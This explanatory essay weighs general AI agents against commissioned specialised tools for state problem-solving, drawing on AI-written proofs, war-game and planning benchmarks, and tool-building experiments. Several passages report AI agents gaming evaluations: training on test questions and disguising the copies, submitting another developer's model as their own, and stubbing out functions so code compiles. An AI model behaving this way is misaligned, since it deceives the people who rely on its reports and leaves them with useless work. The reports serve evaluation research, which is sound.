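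A larger body of evidence appeared on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the families to find the ideas that made each argument work. One recurring pattern was the use of an established method in a new setting. For example, an argument that a certain infinite group lacks a property called amenability uses a 1983 theorem about maps with no approximate fixed points. Another, about whether neighbouring whole numbers have related patterns of prime factors, uses a 2009 theorem about what simple logic circuits can detect.

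If these proofs hold up, they would be good evidence that links between distant parts of mathematics are common and that specialists have missed many of them. For now they are claims, as no one had peer-reviewed the manuscripts when Xie wrote. In his first survey, he labelled the main result as formalised (written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step) for 19 of the 38 families, but he did not run any of those checks. An AI system did the first reading of each family and searched for earlier work, so Xie treats his judgements of novelty as provisional. He also chose the families for the fame of their problems, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI-written proofs in general connect different fields.

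Xie also found manuscripts that resemble earlier work they don't cite. One manuscript, on the motion of charged particles, never mentions a closely related paper that the summary of the model's reasoning cites six times. Some apparent leaps between fields may therefore reconstruct a link that a person had already made. This matters less to a ministry than to a historian, since a borrowed solution still solves the problem, but it weakens the claim that specialists had missed the link.

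### Who found the enzyme system

The same question became a public dispute in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a *reverse transcriptase*, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene lies near a repeating pattern of DNA, somewhat like the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

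Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of such enzymes and asked them to find interesting new ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent then noticed the repeating pattern. The agents also found raw data from a 2022 experiment, which suggested that infected microbes make a lot of the corresponding RNA. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for such an analysis.

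Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years and had analysed the same 2022 data. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he hadn't published the work, but had shared drafts about it with Claude while using the model as an assistant. He does not claim to know that his work guided the agents, and accepts that the overlap could be a coincidence. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished work.

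Whichever account is right, the case gives little support to the third premise. If the agents had help from Mestre's drafts, they didn't make the discovery independently. If they had none, they took less than a day to find something a specialist had already found. That speed is impressive, but it doesn't show that specialists miss such things. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told reporters that many people in the field knew about these systems. The fields were also closely related, since the genes, the repeating pattern and the RNA data all belong to molecular biology.

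Nobody has finished the third step either. Researchers have not established what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary.

### When a link is expensive to check

Mathematics is an unusually good field for an AI system that looks for distant connections. Bloom told The Indian Express that a proof is either right or wrong, and that everyone who has understood it can agree which. A model can therefore try a thousand bad ideas and lose little but computing time, as long as it can recognise the good one. But Wood warns in her comments that an AI system will often find it easier to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. The unit distance proof had nine expert readers, and the simplified version was only a few pages long.

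In medicine, ruling out a wrong link can take a clinical trial. The automatic ranking put 1,024 candidates ahead of fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome. Testing each on 32 patients, as in the 1989 trial, would take 32,768 patients. In practice, researchers would use their judgement to discard most candidates, and a general agent may be better at this than a link-finder that only counts shared terms. The mathematical results are weak evidence that it is, because in mathematics the model could test its guesses by calculation.

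Bloom expects AI systems to start doing similar work in biology, physics, medicine and engineering. Sayan Ranu, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, still sees a gap between the models and the physical world. The size of that gap probably depends on how quickly and cheaply researchers can test a model's ideas. An engineer can test a new alloy in a laboratory within days, while testing a grain treatment might take weeks.

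A general agent might suggest fifty treatments for the fungus in its first hour, drawn from grape growing, forestry and medicine. The ministry would still have to choose two or three to try while the rest of the grain spoiled, and its plant scientists and their tools could help it choose. If the agent's suggestions resembled the AI texts in Ding's study, they would be strong on connections but weaker on assumptions and limits, which the ministry would most need to know before treating food.

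## Finding strategies nobody asked for

OpenAI gave its model the unit distance problem, whereas a government often has to notice for itself that there is a problem to solve. The third premise, that specialists miss some of the best answers, also applies to strategies nobody thought to ask for.

An *option set* is the list of actions that a decision-maker or a tool compares before choosing. Even the best choice from an option set can turn out badly if a better action was never on the list. For example, a tool that ranks five ways to defend a port won't suggest using a different port unless that is one of the five. A state therefore needs to enlarge its option sets as well as choose well from them.

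### Two tools and a missed plan

Suppose a rival's navy threatens the ships that bring a state most of its grain. A naval tool compares ways to protect the ships, and a trade tool compares ways to bring in more food. Each tool scores each move by how much it would help if the state did nothing else, then recommends the highest-scoring move. The scores below are invented.

| Tool | Move | Score alone |
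|---|---|---|
| Naval | Escort the ships to the main port | 6 |
| Naval | Send the ships to a small northern port | 3 |
| Trade | Buy grain overland from a neighbour | 5 |
| Trade | Rent the neighbour's northern railway | 2 |

The northern port is out of the rival's reach, but it has only one road, so most of the grain would pile up on the quay. The railway runs past the port, but without the ships it would have little to carry. If the state did both, trains could take away everything the ships delivered, and the plan would be worth 15. Assume that every other pair is worth the sum of its parts.

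| | Buy grain overland | Rent the railway |
|---|---|---|
| Escort the ships | 11 | 8 |
| Use the northern port | 8 | 15 |

The state follows both recommendations and gets 11, although each tool has answered its own question correctly. Improving the plan one move at a time won't help, because changing either move alone lowers the total from 11 to 8. Let *p* be the chance that the state rents the railway. Using the northern port is worth 15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 + 7*p* on average, and escorting the ships is worth 8*p* + 11(1 − *p*) = 11 − 3*p*. The naval tool should recommend the port only if *p* is above 30%, but it has no reason to include railways in its analysis.

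Researchers who train groups of AI agents to cooperate often meet this problem. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. They earn 3 if both choose A and lose 6 if only one does. A is the better choice only if the other agent chooses it more than two fifths of the time. Agents that begin by choosing at random pick A only a third of the time, so both tend to learn to avoid it. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this trap a *shadowed equilibrium*. In its tests on a similar game, agents settled on a worse pair of actions even when a shared critic scored their actions jointly during training.

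A *joint search*, which scores whole plans instead of single moves, would find the port and the railway. Two tools with 100 moves each would have 10,000 pairs of moves, which a computer can easily check. But ten such tools allow 10²⁰ complete plans. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a joint learner that failed in the available training time because there were too many joint actions. The state could instead check only the 450,000 pairs of moves from different tools, but it would miss any plan that needs three unusual moves at once. It would also need a way to score a pair, since neither tool has information about both the port and the railway.

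An official who saw both lists might spot the plan. The tools would have to show her every option they evaluated, not just the ones they recommended. She would also have to read past the top of each list and know where the railway runs.

A general agent could think about ships and trains together from the start. It could also suggest a move on neither list, such as asking bakers to mix potato flour into bread. A person could suggest that too, and either could fail to think of it.

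### Move 37

On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play in such a position. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose the move about once in ten thousand times. It won the game, and Go players came to admire the move. AlphaGo could only play Go, so a specialised system can find a strategy that experts had not considered.

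AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves, trained first on human games, and another to estimate who would win from a given position. Its search began with the suggested moves but shifted towards those that led to better positions. It had also been trained on a great many games against itself. It could therefore find good moves that people rarely played.

But the move was already among the available options. A Go board has 361 points, and any beginner can list the legal moves. AlphaGo also had the rules, which specify exactly how each move changes the board and who has won at the end. It chose better than people from a complete list, which is remarkable but does not require adding new options.

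A state can use similar tools wherever it knows the rules of a contest or has an accurate simulation of it. In the grain crisis, it has no complete list of legal moves and no simulation that can reliably play out the rival's responses. The goal may also be wrong, since the naval tool is designed to protect ships, but the government wants people to eat. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) similarly contrasts chess, which has a fixed objective, with business strategy, where decisions are ambiguous and nobody can check them until long afterwards.

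### Fission, convoys and hijacked aircraft

People found and missed such strategies long before AI. The physicist Leo Szilard had been looking for a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. When he learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he realised that this might make a chain reaction possible, and with it a bomb. He explained the idea to Albert Einstein that summer, and Einstein said he had not thought of it. Einstein could follow the physics at once, so he had missed the idea more from inattention to the question than from lack of knowledge. Szilard had no authority to act on it himself, so he asked Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt.

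Patrick Blackett, also a physicist, was better placed to be heard. He led the British Admiralty's operational research, the scientific study of how to use forces and equipment well. German submarines, or U-boats, sank a great many Allied merchant ships in autumn 1942. According to an account quoted in *May 1943* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It, 2020), more air cover would help but might not come soon enough, so the researchers looked for anything else the navy could do quickly. Nobody had specifically asked them whether convoys were the right size.

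They compared two years of losses. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, convoys of fewer than forty ships averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5% of them, while larger convoys averaged 54 and lost 1.1%. That is about 0.8 ships lost per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so adding ships to a convoy did not seem to increase its losses.

Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, explain why. If four convoys of equal size merge, the new convoy has four times the ships, escorts and area of each original, but only twice the perimeter. The escorts are then twice as close together, so a U-boat is half as likely to get past them. Once inside, it sinks about the same number of ships however large the convoy is. There are also fewer convoys for the U-boats to find.

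The navy could have studied this much earlier. A Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life, wrote a mathematical analysis of convoy defence that the Admiralty printed in 1918. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* reports that it "went unheeded" and lay in the Admiralty's vaults until after the Second World War. Blackett expected resistance too, so his unit gathered further evidence before making its case. A book review from the Naval Submarine League adds that his finding contradicted naval doctrine. He considered which size of convoy he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic in, and recommended large ones. The navy took his advice and losses fell sharply, but convoy size was not the only cause. Lloyd and his co-authors attribute the Allied success in 1943 to more escorts, better weapons and sensors, training and air cover.

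Blackett's advice also depended on how the Germans attacked. U-boat commanders tried to slip inside a convoy and sink ships one at a time. In September 1940 Admiralty analysts had considered a tactic they called "browning", which would have suited the Germans better. U-boats would stay about 8,000 yards from the centre of the convoy and fire at the whole mass of ships. A convoy four times as large looks twice as dense from the side, so each torpedo would be twice as likely to hit a ship. If the Germans had used this tactic, ships would have been in more danger in large convoys than in small ones.

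Lloyd and colleagues simulated a browning attack on a convoy of 42 merchant ships that U-boats had attacked in November 1942. In the real battle, 14 U-boats sank 15 ships over four days, or 1.07 per U-boat. In the simulation, 16 U-boats fired 64 torpedoes within minutes and sank 29 ships, or 1.81 per U-boat. The simulation assumes that the escorts would not have detected the U-boats in time. The historians claim only that browning could have raised sinkings by at least tens of per cent. Against a much smaller convoy of tankers, browning did about as well as the real tactics.

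The Germans never adopted browning, although they already had a torpedo with enough range. Like the port and the railway, it needed two changes at once. Commanders would have had to give up their favourite short-range torpedo, and each group of U-boats would have needed a leader at sea, whereas Admiral Karl Dönitz directed them from shore. Germany had no comparable operational research, and its propaganda celebrated individual "aces". The enemy's analysts therefore saw the opportunity, because their job was to study both sides' options.

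In 2004 the US commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that the most important failure had been one of imagination. But its report shows that in 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration had mentioned the possibility of a suicide hijacking by al-Qaeda. They thought it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for prisoners. They seem to have confused the unfamiliar with the improbable, a mistake Schelling described. The commission also found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. It recommended making imagination a routine part of the government's work.

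In these cases people mostly had the knowledge they needed but didn't pay attention, and those who did often lacked the authority to change anything. A general agent could read every convoy record and every warning about hijacking, but officials would still have to give it access to the files and listen to the result. A state could also set up a unit, as Britain did, with tools to look for questions nobody has asked. However, the cases may overstate how much attention matters, because historians can recognise a missed strategy when the evidence for it is in the files, and a strategy missed because nobody knew enough probably left no trace.

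### Is strategy the ability that matters most?

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay about the risks of AI, argues that people should worry less about AGI than about "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of people at real-world strategic action. This includes predicting what people will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and planning and gathering resources over years. Such an agent would not have to be good at everything. It could pay someone to solve a Rubik's cube, for example, if it couldn't do so itself.

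If that is right, a state without a general agent has a serious problem, because a good strategist can borrow specialised skills, but a set of specialised tools does not necessarily include a strategist. However, a commenter on the essay expects strategic agents to have only a limited advantage at first, because people would be using many other AI systems. The essay compares agents with the best groups of people, and those groups get stronger as their tools improve. The essay's author replies that AI agents could use many of the same improvements.

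It may also be hard to train an AI system to be a good strategist. Knight Lee (2024) points out in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* that the only sure way to judge a long-term decision is to wait years to see its results. An engineer can test a bridge design in a simulation in an afternoon, but a government might need twenty years to find out whether a new alliance was wise. Even then, it wouldn't know what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

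In a reply to the post, Seth Herd argues that people learn strategy less from their own decisions than from stories of how others succeeded and failed, and that an AI system can study far more of these stories. Knight Lee accepts the point but thinks the stories are a biased sample, because people pass on those that are surprising or confirm their beliefs. Human strategists learn from the same biased sample, so the objection is a better reason to expect slow progress from everyone than to expect people to stay ahead of AI.

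### Language models in war games and planning tests

Recent tests suggest that AI systems can be very good at judging options someone else has supplied. Csaszar and colleagues asked language models to compare 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and predict which would raise more. The projects were still raising money, so the models could not have remembered the results. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final results, while the correlations for 346 managers and three trained investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. The paper is a draft, and predicting which project will attract backers is only one part of strategy.

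Military planning tools also do well when the task is clear. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment called DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the tools were about as accurate as people, although Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the plans would not have worked. According to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people in the next experiment, DASH-3, took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable. The best software took less than a minute, and 97% of its plans were viable. This comparison favours the software because it sets the best software against typical people.

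The software produced three hundred solutions per problem by varying things like routes, timing and supporting aircraft to meet an aim the commander had already chosen. A state could get this range of options from specialised tools, but it would still need someone to ask whether the aim made sense.

An AI system given a long list of options may not consider all of them. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when losing. Payne suggests that training may make it hard for models to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. No humans played the same game, so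 it is hard to know how unusual this was. A state that relied on such a model could miss good options already on its list.

The models also built strategies that spanned several turns. In one game GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack on the last turn before a deadline. The game's random accident rule turned the attack into all-out war. Payne interprets this as exploiting a reputation for restraint, but it may have been a desperate response to the deadline. Either way, no single action on the list described the whole sequence. Agents in other tests in 2026 also took routes that their operators had neither foreseen nor wanted, so the ability to find unexpected strategies is also a risk.

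Before a military staff compares plans, it has to work out what the problem is. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, tested 20 language models on this stage. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief setting out the tasks, limits, assumptions, risks and coming decisions. Experts had written 1,257 requirements for the briefs across ten crises, and another model did the marking. The best model got 62% of them right. The models together did much worse when they had to infer something:

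| Where the answer was | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58.1% |
| Spread over several facts | 49.0% |
| Not stated, so the model had to infer it | 33.4% |

About 60% of the failures were omissions. In one brief about protecting civilians in Cuba, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and recommended publishing evidence of killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. Like the two tools with the port and the railway, it had the relevant information but did not connect it. The 3,000-word limit accounts for some omissions, since scores rose without it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also had no human-written briefs for comparison, so the results don't show that a human staff would have done better.

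Agents can fail to pay attention, just as officials can. In *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), language models played the strategy game Civilization VI, in which an agent learns about its rivals' progress only if it checks. The instructions recommended checking every 20 turns, but the agents checked every 30 to 75. In 8 of the 20 defeats that they could have seen coming, they did not check at all during the last 20 turns. They carried out only about half to two thirds of the plans they had made for the next ten turns. This was a pilot with 23 games, and a reminder built into the software that runs the agents might fix much of the problem.

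Running a simulated company tests whether an agent can keep a strategy going. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models ran a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. They had to infer what customers wanted from sales records and social media while competitors and the economy changed. Only three models ever finished with more money than they started with, and all did worse than a simple program with fixed rules. If whoever wrote those rules knew how the simulation worked, the program had an advantage that a state's tools would not have in a new crisis. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a similar one-year test, three of 12 models consistently made money, and the best turned $200,000 into an average of $1.27 million.

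*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) summarises other business studies in which leading models wrote coherent strategies but had trouble adapting, responding to competitors and differentiating themselves from them. Differentiation is the closest of the three to finding a strategy nobody else has thought of.

Practice may help even when feedback is slow. In *SAGA*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an agent for another Civilization-style game, where the only feedback is a score at the end. When the agent carried lessons from one game to the next, it did consistently better in its fifth game than in its first on four different maps. A government can't replay a real crisis, but it can rehearse invented ones, and its officials and their tools could learn from those rehearsals.

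## How long it takes to build a missing tool

A ministry that finds an unfamiliar fungus in its grain stores, and realises that none of its tools can deal with it, can order a new tool. The fourth premise is that the new tool would arrive too late. *Commissioning* is the process of getting a tool for a problem the portfolio doesn't cover, from noticing the need to putting the tool to use. *Commissioning time* starts when the problem appears, so it includes any days when the fungus spread unnoticed.

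### Six steps

Suppose the ministry wants a tool that predicts which stores will spoil next and which treatment would work best in each. The figures below are invented and assume that people do all the work.

| Step | What the ministry does | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Finds the spoiled grain and realises that no tool covers it | 5 |
| Specifying | Decides what the tool should predict and which mistakes would be worst | 10 |
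| Getting data or a simulator | Takes samples from stores at different temperatures and humidities | 20 |
| Building | Writes the software and trains a model | 60 |
| Testing | Compares predictions with what happens in stores the model has not seen | 15 |
| Putting into use | Connects the tool to the stores' records and trains the staff | 10 |

The total is 120 days, of which building takes 60. If AI did the building in 2 days, thirty times as fast, the total would only fall to 62 days, because the other steps would still take 60.

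AI could shorten the other steps as well. Software that watches the temperature in each store might notice the fungus sooner, and a language model could draft a specification or find old data on related fungi within minutes. The ministry could also start building while samples were still coming in. But if it takes two weeks to see whether a treatment has worked, faster computers won't shorten the test. An accurate simulator would avoid some of that waiting, but somebody would first have to measure how the fungus grows. AI therefore speeds up work done on computers much more than steps that depend on living things, travel, or an official's permission.

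### When a late tool is worth waiting for

A simple model compares waiting for a tool with using a general agent. A problem matters for *D* days, each worth the same. A new tool arrives after *T* days and then solves the problem completely. A general agent starts after *s* days and from then on achieves a fraction *q* of the full value. The days of value lost are

tool: min(T, D)

agent: s + (1 − q)(D − s)

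where min(*T*, *D*) is the smaller of the two, because the state can't lose more days than the problem lasts.

Suppose *D* is 90, *s* is 2 and *q* is 0.6. The agent loses the first 2 days and 40% of the other 88, or 37.2 days. A tool that takes 30 days to build does better than the agent, and one that takes 60 does worse. If the problem lasts only 20 days, the agent loses 9.2 days and neither tool is ready before the problem ends.

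The state's officials would keep working while they waited for the tool. If they could achieve 30% of the full value without it, the state would lose only 70% of the value for each day of delay.

| Response | Days lost, 90-day problem | Days lost, 20-day problem |
|---|---|---|
| General agent | 37.2 | 9.2 |
| Tool in 30 days | 30 | 20 |
| Tool in 30 days, people meanwhile | 21 | 14 |
| Tool in 60 days | 60 | 20 |
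| Tool in 60 days, people meanwhile | 42 | 14 |

With people's help, the tool that takes 60 days to commission does nearly as well as the agent on the long problem. The longest commissioning time at which the tool still matches the agent rises from about 37 days to 53. On the short problem, people's help narrows the gap, but the agent still does better.

The tool does better on long problems because losses stop once it is ready, while the agent allows a small loss every day. Without help from people, a tool that takes 30 days to build does better than the agent on any problem that lasts more than 72 days.

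These results depend on the value of *q*, which is invented here, and none of the experiments on unfamiliar tasks described earlier measured anything close to it. On the 90-day problem, the 30-day tool does better than the agent if *q* is below about 68%, and the 60-day tool does better only if *q* is below about 34%. The model also assumes the tool works perfectly. If the 30-day tool solved only 80% of the problem, the state would lose 30 days plus a fifth of the remaining 60, or 42 in total, which is worse than with the agent. The agent might also improve as it learned about the fungus.

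The model counts every day as equally valuable, which is a poor assumption for anything that spreads. If infections double every 10 days, there will be 8 times as many when a tool that takes 30 days to build is ready, and 64 times as many if the tool takes 60 days. An agent that cut the growth rate by 60% from the start would lengthen the doubling time to 25 days, so infections would be about 2.3 times as high after 30 days. For such problems, an imperfect early response is worth more than the model implies.

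The comparison so far also understates how well the state with an agent would do, because it can use the agent while it waits for its own tool. If the tool takes 30 days to build, that state would lose 2 days and then 40% of the next 28, or 13.2 days in total. The state without an agent would lose 21 days with people's help, so it is still behind, although its tool is better than the agent. Faster commissioning shrinks this gap because both states spend less time waiting for the tool.

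If the problem keeps recurring, the tool eventually does better. Suppose the fungus returns every year for 20 days. The 30-day tool would not be ready for the first outbreak, so all 20 days would be lost, but none would be lost after that. An agent that never improved would lose 9.2 days each time, or 27.6 by the end of the third outbreak. The ministry would benefit from the tool only if it funded the rest of the work after the first outbreak had ended, and if the fungus came back in much the same form.

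### Training a model in ten hours

A *tool-builder* is an AI system, or a team using AI, that produces new tools on request. Some of the best measurements of how fast one can work come from *post-training*, in which developers turn a language model that merely continues text (a *base model*) into one useful for particular tasks. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one high-end processor. The seven tests covered arithmetic, competition mathematics, science, programming, health advice, creative writing, and function calling, which means giving another program a correctly written command. The agents had to find their own data and write their own training software, but they did not have to notice a problem or decide what counted as success.

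In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model to write short programs. The agent's first attempt used 203,178 examples and ran out of time after nearly six hours. It then cut the number of examples, fixed a missing file and trained again. After 9 hours and 20 minutes, the model's score had risen from 0 to 37.3%. The agent's use of Opus cost $4.62, and the processor would have cost up to about $30.

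Scores have risen quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results, including those of its own system, which divides the work between several agents. The last row below is for the versions the models' developers released.

| System | Overall | Function calling | Competition mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 75.9% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
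| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 94.4% | 7.5% | 26.4% |
| TrainExplorer | 39.0% | 92.0% | 11.4% | 34.7% |
| Developers' versions | 51.1% | 85.0% | 29.2% | 70.2% |

The developers' versions have to be good at many things, and expert teams spent far more computing time on them. A state that orders a tool wants it to be good at one thing, so the individual tests matter more to it than the overall score. The agents' models beat the developers' versions at function calling after ten hours of work. But they are still far behind in competition mathematics, which is also a narrow task.

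Rank and colleagues expected the rise to about 30% overall to be fairly easy because, they suggest, base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong form, which a little training can correct. They expected further progress to need more advanced methods. Ten hours may therefore be enough when a model almost has the skill and examples are plentiful, but neither condition is likely to hold for a new fungus.

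More time doesn't always help. Opus 4.5's results levelled off after about five hours, and agents given 20 hours often stopped before ten. *TrainExplorer* attributes part of the problem to "strategy lock-in", in which an agent picks a familiar method and only adjusts the details. Its system starts with a list of methods drawn from more than 300 papers and changes one part of the process at a time to isolate the effect of each change. It switched strategy at a rate of 37.5%, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code, and scored 7.3 points higher with the same language model.

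A fast builder also makes testing more important, because some agents cheated. The researchers flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs for training on test questions or material derived from them. In one run, the agent changed the names in the copied problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed to train a working model and submitted a developer's finished one instead. A ministry could guard against the first kind of cheating by keeping some infected stores secret from the builder. Early in an outbreak, though, it might have so few infected stores that holding some back would make the tool noticeably worse.

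### Half a million lines in eleven days

AI can build large programs quickly if people already know exactly what the program should do. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The old language, Zig, left programmers to manage the computer's memory by hand, which caused frequent bugs, while the new one, Rust, prevents many of them. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that it took 11 days to translate 535,496 lines and pass all of Bun's tests, at a cost of about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.)

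He first spent three hours talking with Claude to work out rules for the translation. After a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed them.

Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a newsletter article for software engineers, that the agents wrote the code in about two days. They then spent about 12 hours fixing some 16,000 compiler errors and about five days getting the code to pass the tests.

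Sumner had to correct his instructions several times. Within two minutes of the first full run, the agents were interfering with one another's unsaved work. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty ones, which met his request but would have made the program useless.

Bun's exceptionally good tests helped reveal such mistakes. The tests make more than a million checks and are written in a third language, so they work on both the old and new versions. Sumner could also use the old program to see what the new one should do in almost any situation. Most of the specifying and much of the preparation for testing were therefore done before he started. Gergely thinks others can do the same if they have an engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests and enough money. The ministry could find the money, but it has no old fungus tool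 to copy and no tests for a new one.

Putting the new Bun into use took longer than building it. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, and Anthropic first included it in Claude Code on 17 June, 34 days later. His team carried out 11 rounds of security review and found 19 faults that the translation had introduced. One appeared only in the version built for release, not in the one programmers use to look for bugs. On 19 July the programmer Simon Willison confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained the new Bun, but Bun's latest regular release was still the old version from May (Willison, 2026).

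An emergency would justify moving faster. A ministry might accept a tool with 19 faults if the alternative was losing the harvest, especially if people checked its advice. It would be more reluctant to accept one that controlled a power grid.

### Working out what to ask for

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows how much work can go into the specification. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a system that improves a population of programs by a process like natural selection. A language model changes some of the better programs, and an *evaluator*, which the user typically supplies, scores the results. Programs that score well are then changed further. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits among its uses.

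According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person sets up each project with expert instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. AlphaEvolve will improve whatever the evaluator measures, so the evaluator is in effect the specification. Suppose the ministry scored its fungus tool by the share of correct predictions, and 95% of the stores were safe. A program that labelled every store safe would score 95% but be worthless, because it would miss every unsafe store.

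Finding a better measure can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve put significant effort over many months into discovering the unstated constraints and the scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Many details became clear only after they saw early results, so they could not finish the specification before they started building. The researchers have since designed an interface to help with this, which may shorten the process. Most of these users were trying to make discoveries, however, and a ministry might settle for something simpler.

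The system that builds the tool is probably easier to get. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. A state and its rivals could all run such a system without Google's help, but the state's experts would still have to write the evaluator.

Some agents also improve the tools they work with. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list two examples in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The Darwin Gödel Machine is a growing collection of coding agents that modify their own code, and it keeps new versions based on their scores on standard programming tests. AIDE2 changes the tools and instructions of a system that runs experiments, and keeps the changes that score better. Both could make a builder faster over time, but only if someone has chosen a good way to score the changes.

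Kirgis and colleagues took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to processors for experiments. An author of each paper then reviewed the agent's work as if it had been submitted to a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team, since 9 of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

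One of the questions was how to detect that a prediction model is receiving data unlike the data it was trained on. Such a detector might have warned the ministry that its influenza tool was no use against a fungus. The agent tested several signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no signal of this kind would. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had settled on its negative result 40 hours earlier than planned. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected its drafts, but the agent responded mostly by adding caveats and never went back to look for a better approach. It finished with 59% of its model budget unspent.

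Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods. The researchers did get similar results when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. A conference also demands originality, which a ministry doesn't need, but the ministry would still have had no working detector after six days.

In the model, *T* can therefore vary enormously between tools. If people know how to build a tool and can score it automatically, AI may reduce the building step to hours or days. But if nobody knows a method that works, building faster may only produce a faulty tool sooner.

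### Judging AI by how fast it learns

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, proposed making speed of learning the main goal of AI research. They use *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI) to mean a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

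They expect such systems to specialise. With limited computing power, a system that learns many unrelated tasks has less for each, and training on one task can make it worse at another. Their main example of a successful specialised system is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They see no reason to expect the best system for folding proteins to also be the best at folding laundry. Where a job needs several specialised systems, engineers would design how those systems work together.

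Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are specialised too, even though one brain can learn medicine, plumbing or chess. They say we seem general only because we compare ourselves with one another. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but ordinary computers play far better than he does.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well in every environment a computer could simulate. A general one only needs the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and they think the human brain has that ability. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

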